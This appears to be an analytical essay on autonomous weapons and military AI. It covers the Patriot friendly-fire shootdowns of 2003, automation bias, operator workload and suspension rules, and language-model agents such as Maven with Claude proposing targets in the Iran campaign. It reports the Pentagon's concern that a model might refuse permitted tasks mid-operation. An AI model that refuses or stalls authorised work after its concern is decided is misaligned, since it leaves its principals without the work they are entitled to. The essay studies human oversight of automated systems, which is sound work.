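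It matters more whether the sensor can measure the fact that makes an object a lawful target. It nearly can when the target is a radar, because the signal comes from the target itself. It can do so less well when the target is a ship. Kraska (2025), in *Distinction, Proportionality, and Precautions in Attacks at Sea in the New Era*, notes that the law allows more targets at sea than on land, including in some cases the enemy's commercial shipping. A missile's record against ships is therefore a poor guide to how it would do under the stricter rules ashore. Even at sea, lawful targets can be hard to tell from civilian ships. War on the Rocks warns that China might put missiles on civilian container ships. A missile with a library of warship shapes would ignore those ships, while one that attacked container ships would also sink unarmed ones with innocent crews.

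It is even harder to tell from appearance whether a road vehicle is a military target. Brimstone's radar could not have distinguished the bus from the pickup truck. A better image might distinguish those two, but not a pickup full of fighters from one full of farm workers.

People are even harder to classify, because their legal status depends on what they are doing. Soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight are protected from attack even though they are still in uniform, and civilians who join the fighting can lose protection without wearing one. A tester can correctly label a photograph "tank" in any context, but the correct label for a man with a rifle depends on what happened before the picture and what he does next. A large collection of labelled images would therefore not give the tester the right answers to score against.

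Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has recommended that states prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict, and restrict the rest. According to Anews, the ICRC warned in November 2026 that the effects of such weapons are difficult to predict and limit, which makes it harder to comply with the rules that protect civilians. When the Geneva talks ended without a mandate to negotiate binding rules, the ICRC called the result a missed opportunity. The campaign Stop Killer Robots also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The UN human rights office also objects that without a ban, armed groups and criminals could increasingly obtain such weapons, a risk that does not depend on how accurate the weapons are.

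Work replies by pointing to human error. An analysis of operations in Afghanistan found that mistaken identification caused about half of the civilian casualties inflicted by US forces, and that people made most of those mistakes. He also cites the cruiser USS *Vincennes*, whose overloaded crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. If software identified targets better than tired crews do, refusing to use it would lead to more deaths.

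This is a good argument for letting software help with identification, but a weaker one for letting it choose targets. Work himself suggests that better data processing might have prevented the *Vincennes* disaster, and such processing would have helped the captain while leaving the decision to him. He expects improvements in "certain domains, such as air defense and air combat", where there are fewer kinds of object and no crowds. Showing that software would tell fighters from civilians in a street better than soldiers do would require comparing the two in streets, and the Afghan figures measure only human performance.

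Another reply appeals to military need. In *Out of the Loop* (2013), a response to Human Rights Watch's call for a ban, the military lawyers Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher argue that the United States and its allies have a substantial interest in keeping a technological edge and reducing the danger to their own forces. The Belfer Center's *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan* (January 2025) calls fully autonomous weapons necessary where jamming makes communication impossible. An invasion of Taiwan would have to cross the sea, though, so weapons that may attack only ships and military equipment could meet much of that need.

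Permission for a weapon to attack people is easier to defend when it is narrow than when it is general. A commander might allow a weapon to attack anyone in a particular trench for ten minutes, after watching the trench for hours and finding no civilians. That would remove most of the doubt about who is there. But a soldier might still raise his hands to surrender during those ten minutes, and a test would have to show that the weapon recognises this, in smoke and at odd angles, often enough for someone to accept the remaining failures.

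Work's own principles imply the same limit. He holds that weapons cannot make legal judgments, and that whoever authorises an attack must know enough about the target, the surroundings and any civilians present to judge whether it is lawful. An operator can come close to meeting that standard with a drone that hunts radars by studying the area beforehand, but not with one that hunts people across a town for an afternoon, because the operator cannot know in advance where people will be.

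## Supervising a fielded system and withdrawing its authority

Air-defence crews have been able to raise or lower a weapon's authority while it is in use, sometimes with a single switch, since around 1980. Much of the evidence on whether people can supervise an armed machine comes from these crews' experience. In 2003, American crews supervising the Patriot missile system shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

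### The modes of Aegis and Phalanx

Aegis is the combat system on US Navy cruisers and destroyers. Its radar can track more than 100 targets at once, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System*. The crew chooses how much of the work the software does. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the main settings:

- **Manual identification:** Sailors label each radar track as friend, unknown or hostile, using its position, speed, radio emissions and reply to an electronic identification query.
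- **Automatic identification:** The software assigns the labels by rules that the crew can switch on separately or together.
- **Auto SM:** The software picks out threatening targets and alerts a sailor, who decides whether to fire. "SM" stands for Standard Missile.
- **Auto-Special:** The software fires at any threat that meets set parameters, unless a sailor stops it.

A captain can switch between Auto SM, which keeps a person in the loop, and Auto-Special, where the person is on the loop, without changing the ship's equipment.

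Operators of the Phalanx gun have a similar choice of modes. In automatic mode the gun fires unless an operator overrides it, and in manual mode it recommends firing and the operator fires. A later version added an infrared sensor for use against small boats and helicopters. The Navy keeps a person in the loop for those targets, which is sensible because a small boat may be carrying fishermen.

Armed forces accepted automatic fire against missiles before other targets, largely because people were too slow to respond. CNAS (2021) traces the automation of American air defence to the kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945 and then the threat of atomic air attack. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers the last two kilometres to a ship in less than seven seconds, so a sailor who needs 15 seconds to approve a shot at that range cannot do so before the missile hits.

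Incoming missiles are also easier to recognise than most targets, because few harmless objects fly low and fast straight at a warship. A missile also has nobody on board. The argument is weaker when friendly aircraft are nearby, because software that mistakes one for a missile will kill its crew.

### How Patriot crews came to rely on automatic fire

Patriot, the US Army's ground-based air-defence system, also has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each shot, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, describes the automatic mode in *Patriot Wars* (2017) as mostly all-or-nothing, with few points at which operators could influence an engagement.

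Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system designed to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where there are many more aircraft that can be mistaken for missiles. Early studies found that Patriot's software handled ambiguous situations badly, and when the system entered service in 1984, the Army told crews not to use automatic mode.

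In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi Scud missiles arrived too fast for Patriot operators to authorise each shot, so crews switched to automatic mode. The Army emerged from the war confident in the system, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, and then reduced crews' training and experience. By 2002, official guidance made automatic engagement the default, according to CSET.

The new default gave the software more authority than the evidence supported. Firing at Scuds had provided little evidence that the software could tell a missile from a friendly jet, and the near misses indicated that it sometimes could not. Hawley had warned about this reliance on the software in a 1992 paper. After the 2003 shootdowns, a senior technical specialist on the Army's investigation told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened".

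### The Tornado and the F/A-18

On the night of 22–23 March 2003, a British Tornado returning from Iraq began its descent towards an air base in Kuwait. The crew of a Patriot battery was watching for ballistic missiles, and the battery's software classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radars) flying straight at them. The jet did not respond to the electronic identification query. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired in self-defence and killed the jet's pilot and navigator.

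The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists several contributory causes:

- The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just the kinds Iraq might have, so they were broad enough to fit a descending Tornado.
- The jet's identification equipment had a fault, probably a power failure, and the cockpit gave no warning of it.
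- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted identification signal that coalition aircraft used.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of the airspace.
- The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had not focused on recognising false alarms.

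If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), an official account of the American investigation, attributes the misclassification to the identification equipment and reports that the crew followed existing procedures. The British board agreed that the crew had obeyed the rules of engagement, but found the rules too weak to protect friendly aircraft. An audit that checked only whether crews followed the rules would have missed this weakness.

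After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted another check before each shot. They had batteries put their launchers on standby, which prevented firing, but left the software in automatic mode. Once a launcher returned to ready, the software could fire it without a further order.

On 2 April, Patriot radars near Karbala reported an incoming ballistic missile. According to Hawley, the officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare. The officer either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The system fired and destroyed a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

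The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), which relays a summary from US Central Command, instead reports that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. According to that summary, operators at two batteries and the centre all mistook the jet for a missile, but the summary gives no reason. Hawley explains that electromagnetic interference created a false track, and that the Patriot missile, finding no ballistic missile, homed in on the jet with its own seeker. He later worked on the Army's study of the shootdowns, so his account deserves weight, but the public sources do not settle what the officer ordered.

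The operators had grown more confident as the stations' reports matched. But agreement between stations is strong evidence only if they are unlikely to make the same mistake. If interference affected both radars, the second report added little evidence, just as repeated test passes in the same weather add less than the same number of passes in varied weather.

### What the investigators found and how authority changed

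The Defense Science Board (2005) identified three main shortfalls. The electronic identification system performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Air-defence units shared too little information, which could leave a battery "very much alone". Patriot's displays, software and largely automatic procedures were designed for heavy missile attacks and were poorly suited to a war with few enemy missiles and many friendly aircraft.

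During the 30 days of the campaign, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles and shot down two friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so there was roughly one shootdown per 20,000 sorties, but the shootdowns made up nearly one in five of Patriot's 11 engagements. The Board wanted operators to have more control over the system's major actions, with new software, displays and training to support them.

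After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, took away their authority to fire even in self-defence. Every shot now needed Air Force approval. Hawley thinks this in effect took Patriot out of the fight, because a ballistic missile often arrives before a distant headquarters can answer. Patriot had defended troops well against such missiles, with eight successful engagements and a ninth that probably succeeded. The withdrawal protected friendly pilots but left people on the ground more exposed, although no more ballistic missiles came.

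According to a military briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of training mainly on ballistic missiles had eroded officers' ability to keep track of aircraft. The Army later added checks on engagement decisions and used cases like those of 2003 to teach crews to question the system's classifications. But Hawley reported in 2017 that training was not much longer than before and that similar mistakes still occurred in operational tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

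### USS *Vincennes*

People added to a decision can still misread the evidence. In July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 with two missiles while fighting Iranian boats. According to CSET, the ship's Aegis system worked correctly and showed a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending.

The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* reports that investigators found the crew had misinterpreted Aegis data on altitude, speed and bearing. The first official account repeated some of these errors. *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, also in the Los Angeles Times, reports that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff said the aircraft was diving from between 7,000 and 9,000 feet. The investigation found that it was at 10,000 feet and climbing.

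The Patriot crews trusted a wrong classification too readily, while the *Vincennes* crew failed to use accurate data. Training should teach crews when each kind of reading is reliable, and systems should make contradictions easy to see. Teaching people simply to distrust machines would have made sense for the Patriot crews but could have made the *Vincennes* crew's mistake more likely. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, the Pentagon planned after the *Vincennes* disaster to change the displays that showed critical information about approaching targets and to give Aegis operators psychological tests.

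The Navy's approach also depended on the time available. According to a 1991 training manual that CSET quotes, identification equipment may malfunction, and crews should send aircraft to inspect a contact that does not reply. If time is short, however, they must assume the contact is an enemy. This rule leaves little room for human judgment, even though the Navy favours it.

### Experiments on catching machine errors

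Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and too little on other evidence. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave students a simulated flying task, some with a computer that alerted them to events and some with only the instruments. When the computer missed an event, students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without it.

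Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries on an identification task in a national security setting. They compared each person's answers before and after a recommendation. They told some participants that the recommendation came from an AI algorithm and others that it came from a human analyst, and varied how they described the adviser's testing, training and confidence. A control group received no recommendation.

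In the experiment, people with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among people who knew the most. A short introductory course could therefore make operators trust AI more without making them better at finding its errors. The participants were members of the public, chosen partly to avoid the effects of expert training, so the results cannot be used to predict how often a trained pilot would accept a bad target.

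Hawley is pessimistic even about trained operators. He argues that people are poor at staying alert through long uneventful periods, and that they lose track of what is happening when software handles most of the work. He recommends training crews on difficult cases, including ones in which the machine is wrong, until they learn when to trust it. But he concedes that simulators cannot easily reproduce the extreme situations in which intervention matters most.

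### How many aircraft one person can supervise

Supervisors also make mistakes because they run out of time. In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007), Cummings and Guerlain had 42 US Navy personnel redirect 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight while doing other tasks. Performance and situational awareness fell significantly with 16 missiles. The results suggested that performance deteriorates once an operator is busy more than about 70 per cent of the time.

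The number of vehicles is a poor limit by itself, because a missile that needs one instruction an hour takes less attention than a jet that needs approval every minute. Suppose each approval takes a pilot 15 seconds and six requests arrive each minute. The pilot can review only four a minute, so after five minutes ten are waiting, and the newest will not be answered for another two and a half minutes. An aircraft flying at 250 metres per second would travel 37.5 kilometres in that time.

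To stay below 70 per cent of their time, the pilot could spend up to 42 seconds of each minute on approvals, enough for 2.8 requests at 15 seconds each. If every uncrewed jet sent one request a minute, one pilot could handle two jets. This is an overestimate, because requests come in bursts and the pilot also has to fly a fighter.

The US Air Force has not stated how many CCAs one person will direct, but proposals range from three to eight per crewed fighter, according to *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026). If each CCA made one request per minute and each request took the pilot 15 seconds to handle, three CCAs would take up 75 per cent of the pilot's time and eight would require twice the time available.

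On 1 December 2026, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition officer, warned that "we risk drowning people in the data once we get it all connected". He said that operators were already overwhelmed by cognitive load and that pilots would need simple, intuitive decisions. A screen with one recommended target and a large approval button is easier to use, but it may not show the pilot the evidence that the target is an airliner. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* likewise warns that systems which reduce mental effort can encourage people to hand over too much judgment.

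The system also needs a rule for requests that nobody has time to review. If unanswered requests expire, the jets may lose good opportunities to attack, but the pilot keeps the decision. If the jets can proceed after a delay without an answer, the pilot is on the loop rather than in it, and the jets have gained authority through a software setting.

### Signs that supervision has become a formality

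A near-total approval rate is a warning sign, but it must be compared with how often the system is right. If a system is right in 99 per cent of cases, a careful operator should approve about 99 per cent of its requests. Suppose an operator approves 990 out of 1,000, and a later review finds that 30 should have been refused. Even if all ten refusals were correct, the operator missed 20 of the 30 errors.

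Shorter review times are also ambiguous. If the median falls from 15 seconds to four, the operator may have become more skilled or may have stopped looking. Supervisors can find out which by planting known errors among the requests in training. If operators still catch the errors, the faster reviews are probably due to skill. Supervisors need to plant many errors, because an operator who catches all of 20 could still be missing up to 14 per cent of errors overall, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

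Other signs are easier to miss in a monthly average. An operator may spend no longer on hard cases than on easy ones, stop opening the sensor image, or approve faster near the end of a shift. If several operators show the same pattern, the cause is more likely the workload or the display than individual carelessness, and replacing the operators will not help.

### What withdrawing authority requires

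The first requirement is a log that lets investigators reconstruct each decision. It should record the sensor data, the software version and classification, what the operator's screen showed, how long the operator took, and every change of mode. For the F/A-18, such a log would show whether someone ordered a launch or a launcher fired because it had returned to ready.

Engineers have to build in much of the capacity to supervise a system and withdraw its authority before it is fielded. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy paper, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is fielded, and calls for certification before the government awards a contract. Experience with the Patriot air-defence system partly supports this argument. Commanders could change within days who authorised a shot, but they could not quickly redesign an automatic mode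 that gave operators little control.

Armed forces also need near-miss reports so that they can learn about problems before someone dies. After the 1991 war, the Army had stories of close calls but did not act on them. A repository like the one in the Senate's draft bill would help only if crews reported honestly, and they may not if a report can end a career. In the F/A-18 case, the Army's board recommended a reprimand for the officer, but Central Command later decided that no disciplinary action was warranted.

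Officials should also set suspension thresholds before fielding, when nobody has a particular failure to defend. Suppose an air force accepts a 1 per cent rate of false identifications and will suspend the function after two in any batch of 50. A system with a true rate of 1 per cent has about a 9 per cent chance of being suspended in each batch. If the true rate rises to 10 per cent, that chance rises to about 97 per cent. A stricter threshold would detect smaller increases but suspend acceptable systems more often.

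The same approach can apply to the people who supervise a system. CSET describes how Tesla, after recalling two million cars in December 2023, added a rule that suspends a driver's use of its Autosteer function for repeated inattention. US regulators opened an investigation into the update four months later, so such a rule also needs evidence that it changes behaviour.

For the imagined wingman, the plan might look like this:

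*Illustration only. The events and figures are invented.*

| Event | Immediate change | Condition for restoring authority |
|---|---|---|
| Two false identifications in a batch of 50 | Pilots identify every target themselves | Engineers find the cause and testers check the correction |
| One missile release outside the operating limits | The whole fleet flies without weapons | The officials who approved fielding approve it again |
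| A pilot misses two of 20 planted errors | That pilot directs one jet at a time | The pilot passes a new set of cases |
| The log from an armed flight is missing | That jet flies unarmed | The logging equipment passes inspection |

Each change to a system's authority needs a named person who can order it without the programme office's agreement. A pilot should be able to suspend the authority of nearby jets, and an officer on duty should be able to suspend that of the whole fleet. The order also has to reach the aircraft, which jamming may prevent. If permission expires ten minutes after each renewal, a jet that never receives the order will keep its authority for at most ten minutes.

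The last requirement is a safe fallback that crews have practised. Handing control to a person is not always safe. On Air France Flight 447 in 2009, ice disrupted the speed measurements, the autopilot switched off, and the crew stalled the aircraft amid many warnings. A wingman that loses its weapon authority could hold its fire and leave the patrol box. A missile-defence battery cannot leave the people it protects, so its commander needs another battery to cover them, or a narrower automatic mode that fires only at ballistic missiles and only while friendly aircraft stay clear of the area.

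## What armed forces now let language-model agents do

Armed forces have adopted language models largely outside the approval process for weapons, because the models run on office and headquarters computers and don't fire anything themselves. The US Department of Defense lets them search and draft documents, write software, summarise intelligence, help with planning, and propose and rank targets. The department says a person still approves every strike.

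### Five uses and their approval points

Office work has by far the most users. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026), the department's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress in May that its GenAI.mil platform, which offers commercial AI models, had over 1.2 million users and more than 60,000 deployed agents. On 26 June, his office reported 1.6 million users and "hundreds of thousands" of agents (CDAO, 2026). Some agents search the US Code, and others give guidance on the law of armed conflict. An office tool can therefore contribute to an attack, for example if a planner asks one of these agents whether a building is a lawful target.

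Staff can build agents themselves. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) reports that an intelligence security official in the department welcomed the opportunities but said that tracking how every agent performs was a major challenge and that governing them all would be nearly impossible.

Military staff use the Maven Smart System for intelligence, planning and targeting. The software, made by the company Palantir, combines satellite images, surveillance and other intelligence on one display. The Pentagon began adding Claude, Anthropic's language model, in late 2024, according to The Washington Post's *Pentagon leverages AI in Iran strikes amid feud with Anthropic*. Staff have used the combined system to summarise reports from the field, track supplies and generate proposed targets. Separately, Pacific Command is developing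 an AI tool for decisions about supplies and risk.

The table shows what the software does without a new request and where a person gets involved. Only the software row is based on detailed published rules, while the other rows are based on official descriptions and press reports.

| Use | What the software may do unasked | Where a person must approve |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting and search | Little; it answers requests, though staff can build agents for recurring tasks | The user decides whether to rely on the answer |
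| Writing software | Suggest code and tests within a task | Before changes to safety- or security-critical functions |
| Intelligence summaries | Scan incoming data and pick out findings | No stated approval before a commander sees them |
| Planning | Recommend courses of action | Before a commander adopts one |
| Targets | Propose sites, give coordinates and rank them | Before each strike |

### Agent Network

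In June 2026 the Department of War announced Agent Network, a set of AI agents for battle management and targeting. The announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders within seconds. It names Palantir and a newer company, Lumbra, as contractors, but does not name a language model.

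According to the announcement, Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and commanders remain in charge of every decision. The agents may still find and identify possible targets and prepare the choice for commanders. If an agent reviews 400 sites and presents ten, the commander can reject any of the ten but cannot judge the other 390. The announcement sets no limits on this filtering, such as which areas the agents may search or how old their evidence may be.

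The department also plans more automation. In a January memo, Hegseth envisaged partly or fully automating campaign planning and kill-chain execution, according to the Jerusalem Post. The April 2026 targeting doctrine anticipates AI that starts actions while people monitor it. The June announcement promised rigorous testing "throughout development and fielding" but gave no results.

### The figure of 1,000 targets

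While officers were planning for a possible war with Iran, Maven with Claude "suggested hundreds of targets", with coordinates and an order of importance, according to a Washington Post report published in early March 2026. US forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, which began on 28 February, according to the part of the report reprinted in The News' *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026). Some press accounts credit a language model with picking about 1,000 targets on the first day, but the original report gave the two figures separately.

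Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) also puts the number of targets hit at 1,000. The "hundreds" came from two unnamed people familiar with the system. Later accounts merged the two figures. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* states that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. In September the Bulgarian news site Fakti, citing a newer Post article, reported that the military had used Anthropic's AI to "detect and destroy nearly 1,000 targets". The March report supports neither version. Apparently, neither the number of suggested targets that were struck nor the number that staff rejected is public.

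Claude's role in Maven is also unclear. The Wall Street Journal first reported that Claude was used for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios", as quoted in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026). A US Air Force officer writing in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* calls Claude an additional "reasoning layer" in Maven. Neither description shows whether Claude worked as an agent, choosing its own sequence of searches, or only answered planners' questions. According to The Decoder, the Guardian reported that Palantir's system also recommended weapons and used automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike.

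### What is known about human checking

Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, said that people kept the final authority over what to attack and when. His statement does not establish how closely they checked the targets. If teams had checked all 1,000 targets on the day of the strikes, at 30 minutes each, the work would have taken 500 hours, or about 21 teams working around the clock. But staff could have checked many of the targets before the war, so the pace of the strikes does not prove that the checks were hasty.

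The US military has a separate, optional procedure called target vetting to confirm that the intelligence behind a target is accurate. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that Central Command reviewed its targets before the campaign, but that it is unclear whether anyone started vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable.

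The best-documented failure happened that day, when two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The site had once been part of a military compound. An analyst noted in 2019 that it had changed, but recorded this in a tool that was not linked to the official target database. The imagery used was seven years old.

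The Pentagon had still not published its inquiry by 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that officials involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg some Central Command staff had relied on Maven to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. If both accounts are right, staff relied on Maven for a check that Palantir had never agreed to provide.

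Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed a person made the final decision. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* finds that the reporting does not establish that an AI system decided on the attack independently. These accounts concern Maven as a whole and do not identify any specific action by Claude.

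Fakti reports that American and Russian diplomats at the Geneva weapons talks in September removed from the draft text a rule that would have required a person to check certain targets identified by AI before an attack. Such a rule would make someone responsible for checking, but it would not necessarily have saved the school, since a person looking at the same old record could have approved the same target.

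### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. That September the Pentagon insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the company's court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

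According to public accounts, neither restriction prevented Claude from proposing targets for a person to approve. Anthropic and the department disagreed about other uses, and about whether a supplier may keep limits that the armed forces cannot lift. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. He accepted that the military makes operational decisions and said the restrictions concerned "high-level usage areas", according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. The department feared that Anthropic might alter Claude to refuse tasks that the department considered necessary and permitted by the contract.

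Both sides had reasonable concerns. A developer knows its model's weaknesses and may see that a planned use exceeds the model's abilities. But a commander cannot plan an operation around a tool that may refuse a task partway through, particularly when the two sides dispute which uses are allowed. They could agree to exclude "fully autonomous weapons" and still disagree about a program that assigns targets to a thousand drones.

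On 27 February 2026 President Trump and Hegseth announced that they would exclude Anthropic. Hegseth formally designated it a supply-chain risk on 3 March, and the department's chief information officer ordered its products removed within 180 days, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Contractors also may not use the products in work for the department, but the rest of the government still can.

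The bombing of Iran began hours after the first announcement. The department could withdraw its permission for Claude in a day, but it had no replacement ready, so the military kept using Claude while it waited for one. One person told the Post that if Amodei ordered the military to stop, the administration would use government powers to keep the technology.

The department had used two laws, and the courts reached different results on them:

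- On 27 August a federal judge in California set aside the designation under the first law, which covers sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". The judge held that openly enforcing contract terms in good faith did not fit that definition, and also found that the department had violated the company's right to free speech.
- On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. That law also covers anyone who may "otherwise manipulate" a product, and the majority held that training restrictions into Claude qualified. The test was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", in the words quoted by ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority found that the department had acted because of the contract dispute and not because of the company's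 public statements.

Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, warned that the government could now exclude any contractor that enforces lawful restrictions the government dislikes. National Law Review adds that the reasoning could apply to ordinary commercial features, such as a supplier's ability to send updates or cut off a customer who does not pay.

Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

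Other developers have meanwhile agreed to supply classified systems. IR-IA's *Pentagon signs deals with seven AI companies for classified military systems* lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection AI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services as parties to agreements of 1 May 2026. The Jerusalem Post notes that the department avoided saying which systems were involved. The department's demand to Anthropic suggests that it wanted these companies to allow "all lawful use" too, but the list of signatories does not show what each contract permits or whether any company kept limits of its own.

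### The August 2026 software instruction

The department's rules for AI-written code are a clearer example of a limited grant of authority. Its chief information officer signed an instruction on "Accelerated Mission Software" on 31 August, effective 8 September. According to *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026), the instruction treats AI-generated code as "unverified input". Developers must review it for security flaws, safety problems and logical errors before adding it to a program, and they remain fully accountable for it. A human must review and approve any AI-generated change to a safety- or security-critical function.

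The instruction also limits which tools developers may use and what data they may enter. MeriTalk reports that developers working on proprietary software may use only AI services that have passed the department's cybersecurity approval. Suppliers must let officials audit their use and must guarantee not to train outside models on government data. Teams must record which models and versions they used, so investigators could later find all the code a faulty version produced.

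These rules let an agent work quickly where its mistakes are easiest to contain, because a team can test uninstalled code repeatedly or discard it before it harms anyone. The weak point is deciding what counts as safety-critical. Suppose an agent changes how a weather module converts knots to metres per second. The change looks routine, but it could make a weapon miss if the weapon's release software uses the module's wind speed. The requirement for human approval guards against this only if someone has recorded that the release software depends on the module.

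If the same principle were applied to targeting, each proposed site would count as unverified until a person had checked it against current evidence. The Agent Network announcement leaves the final decision to commanders but does not specify what they or their staff must check first.

### Whether the grants came in stages

Maven's role grew gradually. The project began in 2017 with software that picked out objects in drone video. Officers used early versions during the withdrawal from Afghanistan in 2021 and in support of Israel after October 2023. Claude was part of the system by the end of 2024. More than 20,000 military personnel were using Maven in May 2025, and over 50,000 a year later. The Iran campaign was the first major war in which the military used Maven with Claude.

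These stages differ from those of a weapon programme, in which testers evaluate a specific function and a named official then decides whether to permit it. There is no public sign that anyone decided separately to let a language model propose targets after it had proved reliable at summarising reports. Permission seems to have spread as more commands adopted the system and found it useful.

Stanley told Congress that the war had validated this approach. He said Maven and a related data platform had helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets and cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds", and that the question was now how to extend the technology to three million users, not whether it works. The strikes are good evidence that staff can use Maven at great speed in wartime, but his figures don't show how many of the targets were wrong. A test record for the targeting function would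 have to include how many proposals were wrong and how many of those errors people caught.

Few of the approvals for weapons clearly applied to the software, because Directive 3000.09 covers only weapons and the Pentagon's AI testing manual excludes generative models. The software had to meet purchasing and network-security requirements, but these do not establish whether a proposed target is correct. Commanders therefore had to do much of that checking when they approved each attack, at the end of the process, when there is least time to investigate.

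### How advice becomes a decision

A program only advises if the person receiving the advice has enough time and information to reach a different conclusion. An officer at Central Command could formally have rejected the Minab site, which was a school, but the display would have shown a military facility, and the officer would have needed a reason to doubt that record. The analyst's note from 2019 would have been a reason, but it was in a system that officers did not see.

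Ranking has a similar effect. If staff have time to examine only 100 of 1,000 proposed targets, the agent that ranks them in practice decides which 100 sites might be attacked that day and rules out the other 900. Officers may also overtrust the ranking, showing the automation bias that affected Patriot crews, but the ranking would influence the outcome even if they examined the top 100 sceptically.

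Faster software puts more pressure on the human check. If staff need two days to turn a report into a proposed target and 30 minutes to check it, the check takes about 1 per cent of the total time. If software produces the proposal in ten seconds, the same check takes more than 99 per cent, and a commander who wants to go faster has almost nothing else to cut. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators' time to review targets was already "exceedingly small".

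There are also fewer people who might notice a mistake, for example by recognising a playground in a photograph. The Post cites a Georgetown University study of one artillery unit in which 20 people using Maven did work that had required 2,000 staff.

Human staff have always filtered what commanders see, and they made the error in the Minab record. Software could catch such errors by comparing the target list with public maps or newer images. After the strike, Palantir built tools to look for evidence that would disqualify a target. AI can also help without choosing targets. The Washington Institute reports that the head of Air Force Special Operations Command credited AI with cutting the time to get intelligence to aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds.

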